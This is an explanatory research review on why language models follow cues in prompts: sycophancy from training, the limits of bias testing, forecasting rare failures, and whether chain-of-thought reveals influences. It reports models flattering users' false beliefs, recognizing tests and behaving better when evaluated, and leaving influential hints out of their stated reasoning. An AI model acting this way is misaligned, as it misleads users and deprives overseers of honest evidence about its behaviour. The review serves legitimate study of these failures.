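Pretraining plausibly teaches models to follow cues in the prompt, since earlier text usually helps to predict what comes next. Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported deference to users in open models, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A model may follow bad cues partly because it has learned to use context.

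Not all of these sensitivities come from pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base. Chen and colleagues also found that a bare challenge like this, which names no other answer, involves different attention heads from a stated opinion. Gupta and colleagues did reverse 75% of such retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama by patching their shared heads. But their conversations included a scripted assistant reply after the challenge, and that reply named another option in about 40% of cases, so they did not test bare challenges alone.

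### Two hundred examples without a cue

The base models rarely followed cues in chat format, which is how most people use models. Gupta and colleagues found that very little training changes this. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, and tested it on prompts where Meta's own assistant had followed the cue. The model gave the cued answer a little over 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 86% to 94% of the time after 50 training steps, depending on which examples the researchers had drawn. The full Tulu-3 fine-tuning, with 939,000 examples, raised the rate to 80%. Even 200 examples of programming help raised it to between 81% and 91%.

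Cues were already known to work on those prompts. On an unselected set, the researchers measured *susceptibility*, the rise in the cued option's probability. It was 6 points for the base model in chat format and 47 points after training on the 200 examples, the same as after the full fine-tuning. The training also seems to have brought existing heads into use, because patching the eight heads from Meta's assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the newly tuned models' changed answers.

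The 200 harmless examples must have taught the model largely to answer questions in chat format at all, rather than to defer, and cue following came with that ability. Before the training, the model answered only about 3% of the unselected questions correctly in this format, even without a cue. A further experiment suggests that the chat format itself may also contribute slightly. Without any training, the researchers put eight ordinary exchanges before the question, either as chat turns or as the same text without the role markers. The model answered the clean versions of 41 prompts correctly in both conditions. On these prompts, adding the cue changed 19 answers after the chat turns and none after the unmarked text. However, the prompts came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

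Whichever explanation is right, someone reading the 200 examples would have found nothing to object to. A developer who filtered out every conversation in which an assistant gives in to a user would still end up with a model that follows cues.

### The final reinforcement learning stage

The last training stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 is reinforcement learning that rewards the model when an automatic check confirms its answer is correct. Gupta and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after this stage in 13 tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Susceptibility rose by 1 to 12 points in 12 of the tests, and 11 of these rises were significant after correction for the number of tests. Susceptibility did not change in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3. However, this stage changed that model's weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-parameter version,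 so the result is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects large models.

The researchers then looked for the change inside the two smallest pairs of checkpoints. They recorded one checkpoint's attention weights on a prompt in six middle layers, then ran the other checkpoint with those weights in place of its own. If susceptibility were 30 points before the final stage and 38 after it, a swap that raised the earlier checkpoint to 35.6 would have transferred 70% of the difference. For suggested-answer cues, the swap transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in Tulu-3 and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2, whichever checkpoint received it, and clean answers stayed correct. In Tulu-3, which shares its base with Meta's Llama assistant, the six layers were 10 to 15. Chen and colleagues saw a user's opinion begin to take effect in the same layers, which makes the result more believable.

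The control results were less clear. A rule set in advance required the six layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. They failed this in Tulu-3, because random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74%. Gupta and colleagues then noticed that layer 17 contained the main head of their circuit, left it out, and tried 20 new random sets for each model. All of these moved less than 30%. Leaving out a layer that belongs to the circuit is reasonable, but they decided to do it after seeing the result and reused the same questions. The paper commendably lists thirteen preset rules that its results did not meet, but these failures are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact percentages.

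### Reward for agreement

The better-known explanation of sycophancy is that people like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred, although raters also favored truthful answers. The researchers also examined Claude 2's *preference model*, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning and was trained partly on such ratings. It scored a convincing defense of a user's misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. That comparison was rather uneven, because the researchers had picked each defense from 4,096 candidates. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the defense, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower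 45% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such scores. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For a prompt that contains a false belief, it follows that:

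new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average multiplier of agreeing answers ÷ average multiplier of correcting answers)

If a model agrees 20% of the time before training and the ratio is 2, it will agree 33% of the time after training. If it never agrees before training, no reward can make it start. In the experiments, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than other answers on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

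This fits well with the idea that models acquire some tendency to go along with claims in the prompt during pretraining, which rewards can then strengthen or weaken. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that only some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

But reward for agreement cannot be the whole explanation. A remark about the first letter of a wrong option expresses no opinion for a model to agree with. The final training stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 also used automatic checks instead of raters' preferences, and a correct check never rewards agreement with a wrong answer. Even so, susceptibility rose by 13 points for wrong few-shot examples in Tulu-3 and by 8 points for distractor facts in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Gupta and colleagues do not know what in the training causes this.

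Current commercial models also seem to be swayed by a user's false belief when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told two GPT-5.6 models, as well as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models flatter strategically to please a particular reader. But past rewards for agreement could still have left a habit that persists when there is nobody to please.

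### Different recipes, different models

Gupta and colleagues found that the susceptibility of Meta's assistant was 15 to 16 points lower than Tulu-3's, although both start from the same Llama-3.1-8B base model. The same training stage can also have opposite effects on different models. Yao and colleagues found that training on pairs of answers made Tulu-3 less likely to give up a correct answer after "Are you sure?" but made OLMo-2 more likely to. Developers therefore have to repeat their tests on each new model, even if it has the same base as one they have already tested and none of the new training data concerns cues.

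Base models already respond to the mention of an option, so a new kind of cue that names one will probably have some effect on most models. The size of that effect is much harder to predict, especially for models that reason before they answer, because the circuit experiments read the answer immediately after the prompt and used models of at most 14 billion parameters. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, its caving rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. All of these experiments also used cues that favor a particular answer. They did not test cues that favor no answer, such as white space in a patient's message or a company description in a hiring prompt, which may affect models in some other way.

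## Why a complete list of undesirable features cannot be written

A developer can respond to unexpected biases by listing more of the features that might affect a model's answers but shouldn't, and writing a test for each. There are several arguments that such a list could never be complete. They differ considerably in strength, and some apply more to a complete set of tests than to the list itself.

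### Combinations, wordings and positions

Suppose a developer has identified 30 features that a prompt can have or lack. They form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and about 1.07 billion (2^30) combinations overall. Combinations matter because a feature that is nearly harmless on its own can be harmful alongside others. In the hiring experiments of Karvonen and Marks, for example, the effect of a candidate's race could depend on the company description, the request to reason first and the top-10% rule. Together with race, these make a combination of four features.

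Each feature also comes in many versions. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 64 paraphrases of a single cue, the user's suggested answer, and inserted them at different places in the prompt. Such differences in wording can greatly change how a model responds. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways that were not meant to trick the model receiving them. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts. When the wording was changed to the "leading method" to encourage "xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. This was the highest estimate among the 25 rewordings, and probabilities as small as the first are hard to estimate, but neither fact can account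 for so large a gap.

Testers don't need a separate experiment for each combination, so the number of combinations matters less than it seems to. If they switch each of the 30 features on or off at random in every prompt, any two features will appear together in about a quarter of the prompts, and they can estimate the effects of all 435 pairs from one set of responses. Precision is harder to achieve, because measuring how much one feature changes the effect of another takes about four times as many prompts as measuring the effect of a single feature equally precisely. The factor is 16 for three features and 64 for four. A developer can therefore test pairs, but will probably miss a harmful combination of four features unless its effect is large.

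The calculation also assumes that the developer already knows the 30 features, which is the harder part.

### Features with no clean version

Researchers usually test a cue by deleting it and comparing the answers. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that this is often impossible, because the information that influences a model may be spread across the whole text. For example, a writer's first language might show in word choice, sentence length and small grammatical errors. A tester could remove it only by rewriting the message, which would change other things too. Imran and colleagues add that current tools cannot reliably remove such features from a model's internal representations either.

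Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a large scale in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They used language models to propose features that might affect decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions, and to write each application with and without the feature. Another model then checked whether the two versions differed in anything else. 42% of the proposed features failed this check, so a large part of the list had no usable test. Some odd cases still passed, such as a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

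Other features cannot be removed. Chua and colleagues note that the options in a multiple-choice question must appear in some order. Every question also needs some wording. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of the same question, its answers had an average entropy of 1.01 bits, about as much disagreement as an even split between two options. The figure for GPT-4 was 0.76 bits.

These problems mostly make testing harder. "Option order" can go on a list, and a tester can compare two orders with each other instead of with a clean prompt. If the answer changes, the model is inconsistent, but the tester still doesn't know which answer is unbiased. Features spread across a text do make the list itself harder to write, because a developer who reads the prompt may not notice them.

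### The same feature in different tasks

One of the seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, QwQ-32B, recommended candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed that they spoke Spanish. The job was in software engineering, and its description did not mention spoken languages. A follow-up experiment suggested that the preference had an ethnic or cultural component and was not just a preference for people who speak several languages. The preference looks like a bias here, but it would be good judgment if the job were at a help desk for Spanish-speaking customers.

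English proficiency is a similar case. Three of the models approved 2 to 5 percentage points more loan applications when the applicant's English was better. Good English has little to do with the ability to repay a loan, but a university that teaches in English has a reason to consider it when admitting students.

Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to the user of their system to judge whether the shift is wrong. This is sensible, since the system has no information about what an employer or a bank legitimately wants. But it means that even a perfect search would only produce a list of influential features, and somebody would still have to sort them into desirable and undesirable ones for each task. (A proof that belongs with the methods that need no named feature makes a related point: without extra information, data cannot identify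 the features that should leave an answer unchanged.)

This rules out a single list for every task, but not a list for one task. A bank that uses a model only to screen loan applications can decide what should count in an application. A developer can also add conditions to an entry, such as "Spanish, unless the job involves Spanish speakers". Both are much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because its users keep bringing tasks the developer did not foresee. People may also disagree about a single task. For example, clinicians could reasonably differ over whether a patient's dramatic tone should affect the advice. But a black square beside an answer is not evidence in any ordinary task, so at least part of a list could apply almost everywhere.

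### The cost of each test

Suppose that a feature raises a model's approval rate by 3 percentage points. To detect this, a tester can submit each application twice, with and without the feature, and count the pairs in which the decisions differ. *McNemar's test*, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, then checks whether more of these pairs favor one version than chance would explain. If *d* is the share of pairs that differ and *e* is the effect, the number of pairs needed is approximately:

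n = (z₁ × √d + z₂ × √(d − e²))² ÷ e²

Here z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm (1.96 for the usual 5%) and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect (0.84 for 80%). If 10% of the pairs differ, detecting a 3-point effect requires about 870 pairs.

McNemar's test confirms this. In about 87 of 870 pairs, the two decisions will differ. On average, the feature will turn a rejection into an approval in 56.5 of these and do the reverse in 30.5, a difference of 26. If the feature had no effect, chance would typically produce a difference of about √87, or 9.3. The expected difference is therefore 2.8 times the typical chance difference, while the threshold for significance is 1.96 times. This gap of 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

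The assumption that 10% of pairs differ is reasonable. In one example, Arcuschin and colleagues report that religious affiliation had a 3.7-point effect on decisions across 2,500 loan applications, with a p-value of about 9 in 10 million. Those figures imply that the decisions differed in about 14% of the pairs.

Anyone testing many features must also allow for false alarms, since 100 tests at the 5% level would produce about five even if no feature had an effect. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The table shows how much harder the correction makes it to detect a 3-point effect. Its last row treats each combination of 30 features as a separate hypothesis.

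| Hypotheses tested | Pairs per hypothesis | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 870 |
| 100 | 2,070 | 207,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,240 | 32.4 million |
| 1.07 billion | 6,100 | 6.6 trillion |

With the correction for multiple comparisons, testing ten thousand hypotheses takes less than four times as many pairs per hypothesis as testing one. The total number of pairs grows almost entirely because there are more hypotheses to test.

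Smaller effects take many more pairs to detect. A 1-point effect requires about 7,850 pairs, even for one feature with no correction. Testers can also run out of realistic inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues had 1,336 inputs for their hiring task. With that many pairs and a correction for 100 features, a test would miss a 3-point effect about half the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues cut the cost of testing by about a third by stopping a test early when the result is already clear or has become very unlikely to reach significance. Varying many features at random in the same prompts can save far more. If a model approves about half of all applications, around 21,000 responses are enough to test 100 features together for 3-point effects, compared with 414,000 for 100 separate paired tests. This only works if the features can appear together without making the prompt absurd.

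The 10,000 separate tests in the table would take about 65 million responses, while language models answer billions of queries a day, according to Angell and colleagues. A large developer could probably run that many tests, but an outside auditor could not. Neither could test every combination, or a feature that nobody had thought to put on the list.

### Failures that have not appeared yet

A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a model gives no biased answers to 3,000 test prompts. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate of 0.1%, ten million queries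 would produce about 10,000 failures.

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But to bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need three million prompts without a failure, and those prompts would have to resemble the ones users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

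Rare answers are a problem as well as rare prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. A tester who collects one answer per prompt could therefore miss a feature that raises the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events that never occurred during development to become prominent in use.

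A developer can estimate how much a list of known causes is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) dates the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in the 1940s. Suppose that a developer has logged 200 failures and traced each one to a cause, and that 12 of those causes appear only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next failure will have a new cause is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

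Of the 200 failures in the log, 12 have a cause that no other failure shares. If any one of these 12 had arrived last, its cause would have been new. So if failures arrive in random order, 12 out of 200, or 6%, is a good estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause.

The estimate is fairly rough with so few failures. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 causes seen only once, which would give 4% or 8%. The general mathematical guarantees are weaker still. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reproduces a bound on the *missing mass*, which here is the total probability of all causes that have not yet appeared. The probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by *ε* or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where *n* is the number of observations. With 200 failures, setting this bound to 5% gives an *ε* of about 12 percentage points.

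The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the failures. If polite and blunt suggestions from users count as two causes instead of one, more causes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same statistic and treats its estimates of novelty as upper bounds because its grouping method keeps some paraphrases apart.

The failures must also be independent samples from one unchanging distribution, as in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). A new version of the model, a new group of users or a new kind of task would change the distribution. If a single customer's faulty template produced 50 of the 200 failures, those 50 would not be independent.

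The most serious limitation is that the developer can only log failures that somebody notices. A biased answer usually looks like any other answer. Reading individual decisions would not have revealed the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because the gaps only appear when a tester compares many pairs. The 6% is therefore a share of the failures that people notice and explain. Developers also can't use it to predict what the new causes will be. But they can use it to estimate how incomplete a list is, and most published lists of biases don't include such an estimate.

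### Forecasts from small samples

A stronger reply to the problem of unseen cases is that rare failures can be predicted before any occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a prompt that gets a safe answer still has some probability of getting a bad one, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A count of failures would treat two prompts that both got safe answers as identical, but one might have a 1% chance of producing a failure and the other a one-in-a-billion chance.

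They first measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Finally, they extend the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that the highest scores will often fall near such a line.

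For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The exponent halves as the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻¹, and one in 100,000 will have at least 10^(−0.5), or about 32%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no failures would have good reason to expect some among 100,000.

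Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts meant to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

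The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, because these experiments measured the chance of one exact sentence.

A second experiment, by Jones and colleagues, is closer to the subject of unanticipated features. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power. They then forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any of the system prompts. The average error was 0.05. On questions where no system prompt in the test set had raised the probability above one half, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a simpler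 forecasting method. The researchers did not need to know which words in the system prompts made the difference, so this counts against the claim that a developer must name a feature before measuring the risk from it.

The developer must still name the bad behavior and be able to measure its probability. This is fairly easy for power-seeking answers, but for a subtle gap in hiring decisions, somebody would first have to decide what to measure. The forecast also does not indicate what to fix.

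The assumptions are demanding too. Jones and colleagues draw the test prompts and the later ones from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the forecast can fail if the scores do not follow a straight line all the way to the rarest prompts, or if the test set lacks a rare but especially risky kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the other kinds. They tested the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though they had split the prompts into test and deployment sets at random.

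An unanticipated feature may well be one of these rare and risky kinds of prompt. If it appears in one prompt in 50,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum observe that no method can forecast a model's scores on rare prompts if its scores on common ones carry little information about them. Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases are easier to predict. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But they tested it only on kinds of prompt that the training had included.

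Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen requests. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The collection contained 25 versions of each request and they split it at random, so most of the "unseen" requests probably had other versions in the 30%. Although the experiment is a good test of forecasting across wordings, it is therefore a poor test of forecasting for new kinds of prompt.

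Forecasting seems most useful for a developer who has a large sample of recent user prompts and a clear idea of the behavior to avoid. The developer can then use it to show that the known tests are not enough. A reassuring forecast is less reliable, because it will be too low if the sample is missing a kind of prompt that causes the behavior.

### Tests that a model can recognize

All of these methods assume that a model treats a test prompt as it would treat the same prompt from a user. However, the signs that a prompt belongs to a test are themselves a feature that should not affect the answer. Researchers call a model's recognition of these signs *evaluation awareness*, and they call it *evaluation gaming* when the model also behaves differently as a result.

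In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to break rules covertly, which may partly explain the low rates of rule-breaking in their tests.

A list of biases could be wrong if models recognize the tests used to compile it. For example, if a model recognizes a bare hiring prompt as a fairness test and answers more carefully than usual, the tester will remove race from the list too early. This might partly explain the gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic company details, although the details could also have changed the models' decisions in some other way. Strange test cases, like the Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia, could also reveal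 that a prompt is a test.

Testers cannot simply delete this feature, because it too can be spread across a prompt. They can weaken it by starting from real user prompts and changing one detail. A model sees only one version of each pair at a time, so neither version has to look like a test. It is also unclear how much evaluation awareness matters for the simpler biases. The 2025 study concerned misconduct, which a model can avoid if it takes the prompt for a test. A model that cannot control how the order of the options influences it would show the same bias whether or not it recognized the test. For conduct that a model can adjust, such as fairness toward a protected group, a test that finds no bias is weaker evidence that the model is unbiased.

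### What an incomplete list can still do

The best argument for lists is that even an incomplete one may still be useful. If many cues work through the same mechanism, a remedy that a developer tests on some of them may also work on the others. There is some evidence for this in small models. Gupta and colleagues used three types of cue to find attention heads that also carried much of the effect of a fourth. The same may not hold for features that favor no particular answer, such as white space.

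A list can also be useful if a few features cause most of the harm. Arcuschin and colleagues found that gender and race or ethnicity influenced decisions in all three tasks, always in favor of women and minority groups. They report 22 findings of gender bias and 21 of racial or ethnic bias, though some of these are different tests of the same bias in the same model. They report only six findings about language ability or formal tone, and these did not appear consistently across tasks. A conventional list that included gender and race would have caught most of what their automated search found.

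But that search could only find features that a language model proposed, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model tends to propose the features that people write about most. The results therefore show that familiar features still matter, but not that unfamiliar ones matter less.

The evidence that harm is concentrated in a few prompts is mixed too. Jones and colleagues say that much of the risk often comes from the prompts most likely to elicit harmful answers, which would make it worthwhile to fix the worst ones. But they also found cases in which no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful answer, yet one was likely to appear somewhere in a large deployment. Fixing the few worst prompts in such cases would leave most of the risk in place.

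A long list is still useful, even if it can't be complete. In the example of the 200 logged failures, an estimate of 6% for new causes means that known causes will account for about 94% of the failures people notice, as long as conditions stay the same. Those are worth fixing. Whether the other 6% is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are, and the estimate gives the same weight to a wrong answer to a trivia question as to wrongly telling a sick patient to stay at home.

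## Whether a model's stated reasoning reveals the cues it follows

Developers would not need a list of undesirable features if a model's chain of thought always included whatever influenced its answer. Anyone could read it and see, for example, that a user's guess had changed the answer. The chains of thought of current reasoning models include influential cues much more often than GPT-3.5's did, but they still omit many, especially subtle ones.

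### Counting mentions

The usual test is to insert a cue and examine the answers that change. In *Lie to Me*, twelve reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint toward a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favored it. The hint counted as influential if the answer changed to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of written hint. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The verbalization rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning was judged to acknowledge the hint. The rate excludes unchanged answers because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to report.

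Chua and colleagues made an early check of this kind by hand. They read 1,040 answers that agreed with the cue, from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it, and for most types of cue they found no mention at all. The exceptions were the suggested answer and the wrong argument, each of which the original GPT-3.5 mentioned in 4% of cases. (After consistency training, mentions of the suggested answer fell to zero.)

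### Rates in reasoning models

Reasoning models learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* cites an Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested two such models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning increased the use of hints, mentions of them stayed below 2%.

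The rates in *Lie to Me* are higher, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, although both studies used the same six categories of hint. *Lie to Me* suggests that its hints were more explicit, its judge used a looser standard for acknowledgment, and the hosted model may have changed. A verbalization rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

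The results in the table depend heavily on the type of hint and the method of judging. For the middle column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the last column, a program searched for phrases such as "professor said" and passed any case without a match to three other language models.

| Hint toward a wrong option | Claude's judgment (%) | Phrase search and three judges (%) |
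|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favors it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A metadata tag gives it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed it | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in over 40% of cases Claude did not think the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A mention could still alert a careful reader, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

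The lowest figure in the table may be too low. A sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers changed to that option. This roughly indicates how many answers might change by chance when a prompt is altered slightly. If 186 of the 650 changes under the earlier-conversation hint happened by chance, and the models didn't mention the hint in those answers, the true rate for that hint would be about 50%.

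Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answers from the same experiment separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, did not use them in any of its 819 answers.

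The search probably overcounts acknowledgments in the reasoning. For the reordered options, it counted the words "pattern" and "sequence" as acknowledgments and found an acknowledgment in about 62% of cases, although the prompt contained no hint text to acknowledge. Many of these matches must be accidental. The low rates for final answers are more believable because accidental matches would only raise them, though the search could also miss paraphrases.

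### A lower figure with a different denominator

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate for eleven newer models, which mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding a Qwen model that reached 57.1% in very few trials. The hints were either a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified or a claim that a user who is usually correct believed it. The 20.7% is not comparable with the rates in *Lie to Me* because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and didn't mention a tag that favored another option. Mehta's figure counts this trial against the model, although the tag didn't influence its answer.

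Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of trials they said yes. He concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out. This does not follow, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could have found the hint there only when asked. Mehta also warns that the wording of his follow-up question may have inflated the figure.

In his main experiment, instructing models to look for hints and report them raised the disclosure rate to 100%, but models given this instruction also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In another experiment, the same instruction raised the share of answers that followed a hint from 29.5% to 53.2% and lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%. The conditions did not use matched questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but asking models to disclose hints clearly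 has drawbacks.

### Subtle cues, images and retrieved text

Written hints are easy for a model to mention, and its stated reasoning reveals less obvious cues less reliably. For *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, the first with a cue toward the right answer and the second with a cue toward the wrong one. They examined the reasoning in cases where the model answered only the first version correctly. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object and a change in the objects' positions.

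Models trained with reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, named the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did, however strongly the cues affected them. But even these models named image cues less often than text cues. In tests without images, reasoning models rarely mentioned the order of the options. The researchers suggest that models mention explicit hints in their reasoning because they treat them as reasonable to rely on.

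The models in the image tests were also more likely to name a cue if it pointed to the wrong answer. *Lie to Me* cites a more extreme result, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The difference may arise partly because a model that can solve a puzzle has no need to mention a helpful hint. Still, most verbalization tests use only cues that point to wrong answers, so they may overestimate how often models mention cues in general.

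Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*. They tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved email. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The reasoning counted as revealing the cue only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference.

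All 15 models stated this decision less often for tool results than for user messages, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is worrying for assistants that read other people's documents, since nobody may have checked those documents for cues.

Coincidence may also explain some of the gap. Each preference had two sides, so an answer could match the cue without being influenced by it, and the model would then have no influence to report. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of coincidental matches by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not eliminate them. Answers matched 58% of the summaries in user messages and 43% of the raw material in tool results. If tool results influenced the models less, a larger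 share of the matches there would be coincidences.

### Coherent biased reasoning

When the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, a reader might still notice that the argument is bad, depending on the kind of error. Chua and colleagues call biased reasoning *coherent* if it is internally consistent and supports the final answer, even if its premises are false.

In one of their examples, the question is what is most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The correct answer is investment tax credits, but a mislabeled example in the prompt pointed to a falling stock of capital goods. In an incoherent response, GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to produce growth and that tax credits could, and then chose the falling stock. In a coherent response, it argued that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology, which raises productivity. A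 reader needs to know some economics to object to this argument, but not to notice that the incoherent response contradicts itself.

In this analysis, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, contained reasoning that was biased but coherent. Chua and colleagues chose MMLU because they could not judge the correct answers themselves but could judge whether an argument held together. Many users are in the same position when they ask a model about medicine or law. Training can also make the problem worse, because human raters who find such an argument convincing will reward the model for it.

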